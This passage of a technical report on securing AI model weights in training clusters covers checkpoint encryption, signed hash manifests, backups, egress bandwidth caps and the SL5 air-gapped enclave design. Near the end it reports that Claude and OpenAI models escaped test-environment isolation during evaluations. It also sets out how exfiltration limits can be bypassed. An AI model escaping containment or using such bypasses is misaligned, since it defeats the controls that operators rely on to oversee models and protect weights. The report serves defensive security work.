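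The public demonstration is much weaker evidence than a test on real hardware. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains that the demonstration uses invented attestation reports and a placeholder key, and loads no weights. The broker released the key for the approved software and withheld it when the measurement changed. The reference software also passed all 91 of its own tests, but none checked an accelerator's cryptographic evidence. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had run the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but others can't confirm this from the public tests.

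Even in a complete implementation, approving a measurement wouldn't make the software safe. Siddique points out that an approved program with an export function can still export the weights. Pogorelec adds that the broker would accept a report signed with a stolen attestation key.

The standard also requires servers to renew their permission regularly, and to stop and erase the key if that permission lapses. This suits a customer's server, whose owner might break a contract, but in a training run, a long broker outage would stop the whole cluster. A developer who adapted the standard for checkpoints should require permission at each restart but not while a healthy job is running. The developer would also need to approve each software update in advance, or a restarted job with a new measurement wouldn't get its keys.

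### How much encryption slows checkpoints

The reference cluster takes 7 seconds to write a 14 TB checkpoint. If encryption reduces the write speed by a fifth, this becomes 8.75 seconds. With the best checkpoint interval, the time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work rises from 3.6% to 4.0%, which adds almost ten hours to a 90-day run.

Memory copies and poorly organised software cause most of this delay, and the encryption arithmetic adds little. Asad and Grunseid measured about 13.9 GB per second for AES-GCM on a single processor core. At that speed, each server could encrypt its 6.8 GB share of the checkpoint in half a second and start sending the first part to storage before it finished.

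In *Lustre Client Encryption*, Buisson (2023) tested one client with 20 processor cores and fast solid-state storage. Encryption slowed large writes by 5–10%, small writes by 15%, and reads by less than 10%. In the first benchmarks, it had slowed large writes by 30–35%. These slowdowns are much smaller than the earlier ones for encrypting Lustre's connections, and client encryption also protects stored data.

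Zhu, Li and colleagues report that saving a model took about 62% longer on average with encryption. That average appears to leave out the two largest models, which took 81–96% longer. For one tensor of about 300 MB, copying data in memory caused 78% of the extra time and encryption caused 22%. The tests wrote to an ordinary hard disk, so they show that a careless implementation can slow saving but don't predict the slowdown on a cluster.

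| Case | Reduction in write speed | Time to write 14 TB | Loss from saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | None | 7 s | 3.6% |
| Buisson's results for large writes | 5–10% | 7.4–7.8 s | 3.7–3.8% |
| Example | 20% | 8.75 s | 4.0% |
| Buisson's first benchmarks | 30–35% | 10–10.8 s | 4.3–4.5% |
| *CryptoTensors* prototype | 38–49% | 11.3–13.7 s | 4.6–5.0% |

Asynchronous checkpointing hides almost all of these delays, as long as each save finishes before the next begins. Sawdon (2016), in *Encryption*, described a similar effect in IBM's parallel file system, where the delay is noticeable only for random reads and writes that the program has to wait for. *LayerCheck* (2026) found that systems that saved after every training step stalled visibly once saving took longer than a step. The reference cluster's 10-second step leaves just enough time for an 8.75-second write,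 but not for one that takes 11.3 seconds.

Encryption on the storage server also takes less processing than it used to. Cloudflare (2020) made Linux's disk encryption at least twice as fast on its own machines. Linux now has settings that let encrypted data skip some of the queues it used to pass through. On Stefan's Ceph cluster, encryption for one busy drive used almost two processor cores without these settings and no noticeable processor time with them. Ceph's own benchmark used a version of Linux too old to support them.

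### Hash trees and signed manifests

Encryption doesn't always reveal tampering. AES-GCM detects any change, but Lustre's client encryption uses a different AES mode with no authentication tag. Buisson notes that changing a single encrypted byte makes decryption return garbage. A training job might load that garbage as weights without an error.

A cryptographic hash can show whether a file has changed. Even a tiny change produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct another file with the same hash. The training job can hash each shard when writing it, then hash it again after loading it and compare the two.

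A hash tree lets a server check part of a large file. The software divides the file into blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one root hash remains. For a 14 TB checkpoint in 1 MB blocks, the tree has 14 million hashes at the bottom and 24 levels above them. To verify one block, a server needs the trusted root and 24 other hashes, which take up 768 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

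Tinfoil (2026) uses dm-verity, a hash-tree system in Linux, to check model weights as a server reads them. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system software since 2013. It suits data that nobody needs to change, such as datasets and finished checkpoints. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the bottom level of the tree for the reference checkpoint takes up about 109 GB, less than 1% of the checkpoint's size.

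The root hash is useful only if the attacker can't replace it. The usual protection is to list the files and their hashes in a manifest and sign it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard for this, OpenSSF Model Signing. One signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model, including weights, configuration and datasets, so nobody can replace a file unnoticed. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the weights don't have to change.

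Google (2025) presents such signatures as a way to verify a model's integrity and origin at every stage from training to use. Nvidia signs each version of the models in its online catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has adopted the standard too. The software *model-signing 1.1.1* can use signing keys stored in hardware devices. For checkpoints, the signing key should be on a separate machine, because otherwise anyone with root access to a training server could sign anything.

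The same method works for datasets. In a proposal to the IETF with no official standing, Sharif describes a signed hash tree covering every document in a training dataset. Showing that a particular document was included in a dataset of 10 billion documents would take 34 hashes.

### Hashing 14 TB

If one processor core can hash 2 GB per second, it would need almost two hours to hash the whole checkpoint. If each of the 2,048 servers uses one core to hash its own 6.8 GB, the job takes about 3.4 seconds. The servers can do this during the 7-second write, since each sends only about 1 GB per second to storage.

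On a restart, every server receives 875 GB of checkpoint data, because each copy of the model occupies 16 servers. Hashing all of it on one core would take more than seven minutes, or about 4% of the run if a failure occurs every three hours. Instead, each server can check a different 1/2,048 of the checkpoint and pass it to the others over the training fabric, which again takes 3.4 seconds but requires the servers to trust one another. Alternatively, each server can use 64 cores to check everything it receives in about 7 seconds. For a valuable run, the second option is worth the extra few seconds.

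In either case, the server should copy the data into its own memory before checking it. If it checks a file in shared storage and then reads the file again, an attacker can change the file in between.

### Files that can run code

Loading a malicious checkpoint can compromise a server. Many PyTorch programs save data in Python's pickle format, which contains instructions for rebuilding objects. An attacker can write instructions that run any program with the job's permissions when the file is loaded. Zhu, Li and colleagues describe Safetensors, a popular alternative from Hugging Face. A Safetensors file has a header that lists each tensor's name, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers, so loading it runs no code from the file.

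Safetensors doesn't make the weights trustworthy, and model code distributed in a separate file can still be malicious. Training checkpoints are also harder to convert to safetensors than finished models, because they often include other objects, such as the position in the dataset and the state of the random number generator. Developers can store these as plain numbers and text. Where pickle is unavoidable, the server should verify the file's signature before opening it and allow only approved object types.

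### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A signature shows that someone with the signing key approved certain files and that the files haven't changed since. It doesn't show what happened to the files before they were signed.

| Problem | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A storage server changes a shard after signing | Yes |
| A dataset contained poisoned documents before signing | No |
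| A faulty accelerator produced wrong weights before the save | No |
| An attacker with a stolen key signs a false checkpoint | No |
| An attacker replaces the latest checkpoint with an older signed one | Only if the job knows which training step to expect |
| Software changes the weights in memory after the check | No |

Loading an older checkpoint in place of the latest is the easiest of these problems to overlook, because every file in it is genuine. The manifest should therefore include the run name and training step, and the scheduler should keep its own record of the latest step. To catch wrong weights, the operator can test some checkpoints on a fixed set of texts and look for unexpected changes in accuracy. These tests find serious damage but may miss a subtle back door.

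Guo and Tomlinson want operators to record the custody of data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. Signing a dataset covers only the first part of that record, because a signature doesn't show which documents the job used. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system that produces a verification record of the training data while the job runs. In a very small test with 100 million parameters, training loss was identical with and without the system. The paper's performance measurements used a model of about one billion parameters on a single accelerator, so they don't show whether the method would work on the reference cluster.

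### Checking a whole file system

The draft of SP 800-234 calls regular integrity checks of an entire parallel file system infeasible because of the amount of data. This is reasonable, since reading 100 PB at 2 TB per second would take almost 14 hours and leave no bandwidth for training. The draft reaches a similar conclusion about regular malware scans and recommends scanning processes as they run.

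Checking files when the job writes and loads them answers much of this objection, because it covers the data that affects training without a full scan. However, the draft may discourage operators from doing even this, because it limits the integrity control to system software, firmware and information, and excludes files that users manage. An operator could follow it literally without ever checking the weights.

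Data that nobody loads for months still needs occasional checks, or the operator may discover a damaged backup only when it is needed. Checking a random sample of blocks can detect widespread damage. If 0.1% of the blocks are bad, a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one. Such a sample would almost certainly miss a single altered block, so a job must still check everything it loads.

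### Snapshots and backups

Hashes can show that a checkpoint has changed, but restoring it requires an older copy that the attacker couldn't reach. Nobody, including an administrator, should be able to change or delete a locked snapshot before a set date. The lock has to last longer than it might take to discover tampering. Keeping every checkpoint for one day and one per day for 90 days would require about 4.4 PB in the reference cluster. Returning to a checkpoint from the previous day would lose up to 393,000 accelerator-hours of work, a large loss but far smaller than starting again.

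Attackers can get around a retention lock by moving the system's clock forward, destroying the encryption keys or erasing the drives through the management network. A backup on a separate system, with its own administrators and a separate copy of the keys, protects against all three. Sending one 14 TB checkpoint a day to this backup takes about 19 minutes over a 100 Gb/s link.

In their draft, Guo and colleagues are less strict about backups. They write that full backups may be too expensive, that temporary "scratch" storage usually has none, and that intermediate results often have little value in themselves. They give priority to configuration files and critical project data. That advice fits a simulation that scientists can run again, but a checkpoint is an intermediate result that may represent months of work, so operators should classify it as critical project data. Guo and colleagues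 also want users to copy their results promptly to outside archives, which would be dangerous for confidential weights.

Encrypted files can be awkward to back up. Buisson explains that Linux normally refuses to open them without their key, so an administrator would need the users' keys or have to make readable copies. His proposed solution, which would let backup software copy the encrypted contents directly, was still in progress in 2023. Encrypting in the training program avoids this problem because the file system treats the result as an ordinary file.

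### Stray checkpoint copies

Copies of the weights also accumulate outside the official checkpoint store. Training software may leave them on local drives or in other servers' memory to speed up recovery. Engineers convert checkpoints to other formats for testing, and a crashing program may write its memory to a file. Object stores can retain old versions and parts of unfinished uploads.

Destroying a checkpoint's key makes its encrypted copies unreadable but does not affect these readable ones. Each server can encrypt its local drives with a key that it generates at startup and keeps only in memory, so the files become unreadable when the server loses power. Operators should also disable or encrypt memory dumps on training servers and have conversion programs write only to encrypted storage. The key service's log helps operators find the remaining readable copies because it shows which jobs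 received a key and could have made one.

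## Limiting what can leave the cluster

An intruder with root on a training server can read the weights in its memory, however well the operator protects the stored copies, but still has to get them out of the cluster. Weights are large, while much of the data a cluster legitimately sends out is small, such as test scores, log summaries and text for researchers to read. An operator can therefore cap egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the cluster, at a level that suits this traffic but makes copying the weights take days or months. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, saying it aimed to make theft very difficult to finish before someone notices, even for an attacker who has otherwise compromised its systems.

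### How long a theft takes

The reference model's weights take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing this by the speed of the outgoing link gives the minimum time needed to transfer the weights out of the cluster.

| Outgoing limit | 2 TB (full weights) | 500 GB (same model, 4 bits per weight) | 50 GB (model a tenth the size, 4 bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |
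| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 67 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days | 4.6 days |

The middle column is the safer one to plan with. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 is a common way to run models on cheaper hardware, and a thief would probably accept the small loss of quality. The same cap protects smaller models much less, so a limit chosen for a company's largest model may be far too high for its smaller ones.

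The right bandwidth cap depends on how quickly the operator can detect an intruder. If detection may take 30 days, the cap has to be below 1.5 Mb/s to keep 500 GB from leaving in that time. If it takes one day, 46 Mb/s is low enough. Better monitoring therefore lets the operator give researchers more bandwidth.

A low cap also makes theft easier to notice. To take 500 GB over a 1 Mb/s link in 46 days, a thief would have to fill the link day and night. A thief who used only 5% of the link, to blend in with normal traffic, would need two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be out of date. On a 100 Mb/s link, 5% would be enough to finish in nine days. The cap should therefore be close to what the cluster normally sends, so that a thief has little spare capacity to use.

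The limit also has to apply to total outbound traffic. If each of the reference cluster's 2,048 servers could send 1 Mb/s to the outside, together they could send 2 Gb/s, enough to move 500 GB in 33 minutes. The same problem arises when several sites hold copies of the model. If ten sites were each capped at 1 Mb/s, a thief who had broken into all of them could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in less than five days instead of 46.

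### From blocked destinations to an air gap

Operators can restrict egress in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Control | What the operator has to trust | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny rules | The firewall, its administrators and every approved destination | Fast transfers to an approved destination |
| Rate-limited gateway | The gateway's software and settings | Theft of small files, and slow copying that nobody notices |
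| Hardware cap | The device's design and installation | The same thefts as a rate-limited gateway |
| One-way device pointing inwards | The installation, and the absence of any other way out | Harmful data coming in |
| Full air gap | The people and drives that enter and leave | Drives carried out, hidden transmitters and harmful data on incoming drives |

Because all of these sit at the edge of the cluster, they don't slow the exchange of gradients inside it.

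With default-deny rules, a firewall or switch blocks every outgoing connection except those to a short list of approved destinations. This stops malicious software from contacting an attacker's server directly. But if an operator approves a public cloud storage service so that jobs can save results, a thief can open an account with the same service and send the weights to it. Approving only individual accounts is safer, and running an internal copy of whatever the jobs need is safer still.

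A rate-limited gateway slows traffic to the approved destinations. Guo and Tomlinson mention such gateways only briefly and suggest no figures. Gateways usually work with an allowance that builds up at a fixed rate to a fixed maximum, and each outgoing packet uses some of it. The most that can leave in a time t is

maximum allowance + rate × t

The maximum allowance matters as much as the rate limit. With a 10 GB allowance and a 1 Mb/s limit, a thief could send out 10 GB at once, which would take 22 hours at the limited rate. Anyone who controls the gateway can also change the limit.

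A hardware cap limits how fast data can leave the cluster without relying on a software setting that an attacker could change. The simplest version is a link whose electronics can't exceed a low speed, such as an old 10 Mb/s network port. Many modern ports can run at several speeds, so the operator has to choose a device that supports only the slow one, or a purpose-built limiter with no remote controls. An attacker who takes over every computer in the cluster still can't speed up the link. The cap fails if data can leave by another route, such as a forgotten connection on the management network.

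A one-way device, often called a data diode, typically has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with no fibre leading back, so software can't reverse it. A diode that points into the cluster lets in datasets and updates and lets nothing out. One that points outwards prevents outsiders from sending commands to the cluster but doesn't stop theft, so it also needs a cap on how much data can leave.

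Diodes also avoid the slow imports that caps can cause. TCP requires the receiver to acknowledge packets, and those acknowledgements count as outgoing traffic. If the receiver sends 64 bytes for every two 1,500-byte packets, a 1 Mb/s outgoing cap limits imports to about 47 Mb/s. At that speed, 500 TB of licensed video would take 2.7 years to arrive. Larger packets and less frequent acknowledgements help, but a diode avoids the limit because transfers through it don't use acknowledgements. Instead, the sender adds error-correcting data and the receiver checks the files' hashes.

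With a full air gap, no network connects the cluster to the outside, and people carry data in and out on drives. This makes remote theft very hard, but someone could still carry the whole model out on a 2 TB drive in their pocket. Incoming drives can also carry malware. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, is widely believed to have reached the plant's isolated computers on USB drives.

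### Small secrets

Bandwidth caps provide almost no protection for anything small. At 1 Mb/s, a 1 MB file of training code can leave the cluster in 8 seconds, and a 32-byte encryption key in about a quarter of a millisecond. No usable cap could prevent this, because one low enough to hold back a key would also block a researcher's one-line message.

A stolen key can also let a thief get around the cap on weights. A thief who already has an encrypted checkpoint, perhaps from a backup site or a lost drive, needs to take only the key out of the cluster, not the 2 TB checkpoint. The cap therefore works best when the keys never leave a hardware security module.

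A model's answers are another kind of data that is small but valuable. Guo and Tomlinson describe distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's answers to many questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate it. At about 4 bytes of text per token, a 1 Mb/s link can carry 2.7 billion tokens a day, which may well be enough for useful imitation. The operator has to control distillation by limiting who can query the model and how much.

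### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic's egress limits were part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. In its May 2025 report on the safeguards, Anthropic calls the limits preliminary and more experimental than many of the other 100-plus new controls. One early benefit was that staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which also helped them detect intrusions. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time and wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks.

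The report gives no bandwidth figure, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. It also says the company was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, who are the attackers most likely to copy weights slowly.

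More than a year later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. These changes were part of a security effort that began in April 2026, for which Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers and paused most new product features. The new default suggests that at least some clusters had allowed outgoing traffic by default until then, even though default-deny rules are the most basic of these controls. Anthropic didn't say in the statement whether it had tightened the bandwidth limits.

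A configuration mistake can defeat a default-deny policy. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from another company's test environment, where such a mistake had left internet access open. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on a single layer of defence, and now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Operators of training clusters can test their own isolation by having a program on each type of server try to reach an outside address. The attempt should fail and set off an alarm.

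OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI has since added network controls designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet, and it is further restricting access to weights. It says these changes, together with more monitoring and alignment work, have required substantial engineering and delayed frontier research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI doesn't mention a bandwidth cap in the account.

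These are the companies' own descriptions, and neither includes a test of how much data an intruder could get out. Such a test would be fairly easy to design. An operator could store 2 TB of random numbers where the weights would normally be, ask an internal team to try to smuggle them out, and record how much got out before anyone noticed.

### The SL5 design

The SL5 standard combines an air gap around the whole network with a hardware cap on what can leave each weight enclave inside it. The air-gapped network can include several linked data centres and even remote offices.

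Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit should make copying the weights infeasible within whatever time the company considers acceptable, even if nobody detects the attempt. They also recommend monitoring, including checks for data hidden inside legitimate output. Unlike these checks, the limit works without detecting hidden data, because hidden data uses bandwidth like any other data.

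The standard doesn't set a numerical threshold, and Thiergart and colleagues list it among their open questions. Keeping a 500 GB copy of the reference model from leaving within a year would require a limit of about 127 kilobits per second. That is enough for roughly 4,000 tokens of text per second, ample for human readers but not for a large group of AI agents.

The main intended user is a company close to automating its AI research, which might run 10,000 agents at once. If each agent produced 50 tokens per second and every token crossed the boundary, the enclave would need 16 Mb/s of outgoing bandwidth, enough for an attacker to steal 500 GB in under three days. To reduce this traffic, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that software in the enclave could remove the model's reasoning and pass on only its answers, combine results before sending them, or extract only the necessary information.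 If 95% of the tokens stayed inside, the enclave would need only 0.8 Mb/s, and the same theft would take 58 days.

Another suggestion is to divide the research between two models. The most capable model stays in the enclave and sends out a short plan for an experiment. A less capable model in the outer network writes the code and runs it in a confined environment. The plan might be a few kilobytes, even if the experiment needs a lot of code. This would work best for research that the less capable model can carry out without much help, since every request for clarification crosses the boundary again.

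Only tested and signed code may run inside an enclave, and the standard bans interactive coding there. An engineer therefore couldn't simply log in to find out why one server is slow. If this added an hour to diagnosing a fault that had stopped the whole reference cluster, it would waste 16,384 accelerator-hours. Operators would need to prepare and approve a good set of diagnostic programs before the run starts.

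Thiergart and colleagues also haven't decided whether enclaves should be separated by rack, room or building. For a large training run, network traffic largely determines how large the enclave has to be. The reference cluster's accelerators send about 508 TB per step, so all of them would have to be in the same enclave.

### What slows down or has to move by drive

The bandwidth limit also prevents the owner from sending the weights quickly over the network. At 1 Mb/s, moving a finished 2 TB model to a site that serves customers would take half a year. Under SL5, the weights would have to travel on an encrypted drive instead. If filling the drive, transporting it and loading the data takes nine hours, the average transfer rate is almost 500 Mb/s. This delay hardly matters for a model released every few months. Protecting the new site is much harder, because it needs its own enclave.

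Off-site backups face the same limit. Sending one 14 TB checkpoint a day requires an average of 1.3 Gb/s, far more than a useful cap allows. The operator can keep most backups inside the enclave and carry an encrypted copy on drives to another guarded site, perhaps once a week. A fire could then destroy up to a week of training, or about 2.75 million accelerator-hours on the reference cluster. More frequent trips would reduce this loss but leave more drives to guard.

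Logs also have to stay inside, because a 1 Mb/s link can carry only 10.8 GB of the 177 TB that the reference cluster might produce each day. Security staff would need to analyse the logs within the enclave and send out only alarms and summaries.

Software updates and new datasets enter the cluster, so a cap on outgoing traffic affects them less. They must still pass through a staging area, which the SL5 standard requires to be physically separate from the internal systems. Automated screening checks everything, and people review at least a sample of what it flags. The delay is acceptable for a dataset but riskier for an urgent security fix, because the cluster stays vulnerable until the fix arrives. Operators should have a faster procedure for signed updates from known suppliers, which includes testing each update on a few machines first.

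Remote research becomes much less convenient. SL5 allows staff to work from other cities, but only in offices that meet the same physical requirements as the data centre, so they cannot work from home. A bandwidth cap also rules out some ordinary tools. For example, a 1 Mb/s cap would be too low for a shared screen that uses 5 Mb/s, but ample for sending a text report.

Limits on outbound bandwidth slow training across several sites the most. Each site sends 2 TB of gradients per step. Even if developers could shrink that a thousandfold, to 2 GB, each exchange would take 4.4 hours at 1 Mb/s.

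### Objections and replies

A cap relies on the model being much larger than the outputs people need from it. This is plausible for a research cluster but often false for a commercial service. A service that generates 10 million tokens per second needs 320 Mb/s, enough for 500 GB to leave in three and a half hours. A thousand video streams at 5 Mb/s each need 5 Gb/s, which would allow the same theft in 13 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues accept that an operator needs other controls when outputs are this large. They also expect the most valuable models to earn more from internal research than from customers, which would make small outputs more realistic. A company that wants to sell access to its best model can't rely on small outputs, and would have to serve customers from separate enclaves with higher limits and much faster detection.

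Critics could also argue that a cap protects the wrong thing, because a competitor may gain more from a few pages of training methods than from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count research and software among the assets to protect, but they design the cap to protect the weights and rely mainly on the outer air gap and staff vetting to protect code. This division is fair, but it leaves code less protected than weights, since many more people and programs need access to code.

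Disruption to research is a harder objection to dismiss. Thiergart and colleagues ask companies only to be ready to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This postpones most of the disruption, although a company would still pay for the facilities in advance and might find that its research tools don't work behind the boundary. Trying an egress cap on one cluster would reveal many of those problems early. Anthropic similarly describes its egress limits as preparation for a possible move to air-gapped networks.

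Thiergart and colleagues have no answer yet for training across several sites, but they say new evidence about the security of long-distance links could change the requirement. Until then, a developer who needs more power than one site can supply has to choose between the full SL5 design and training at that scale.
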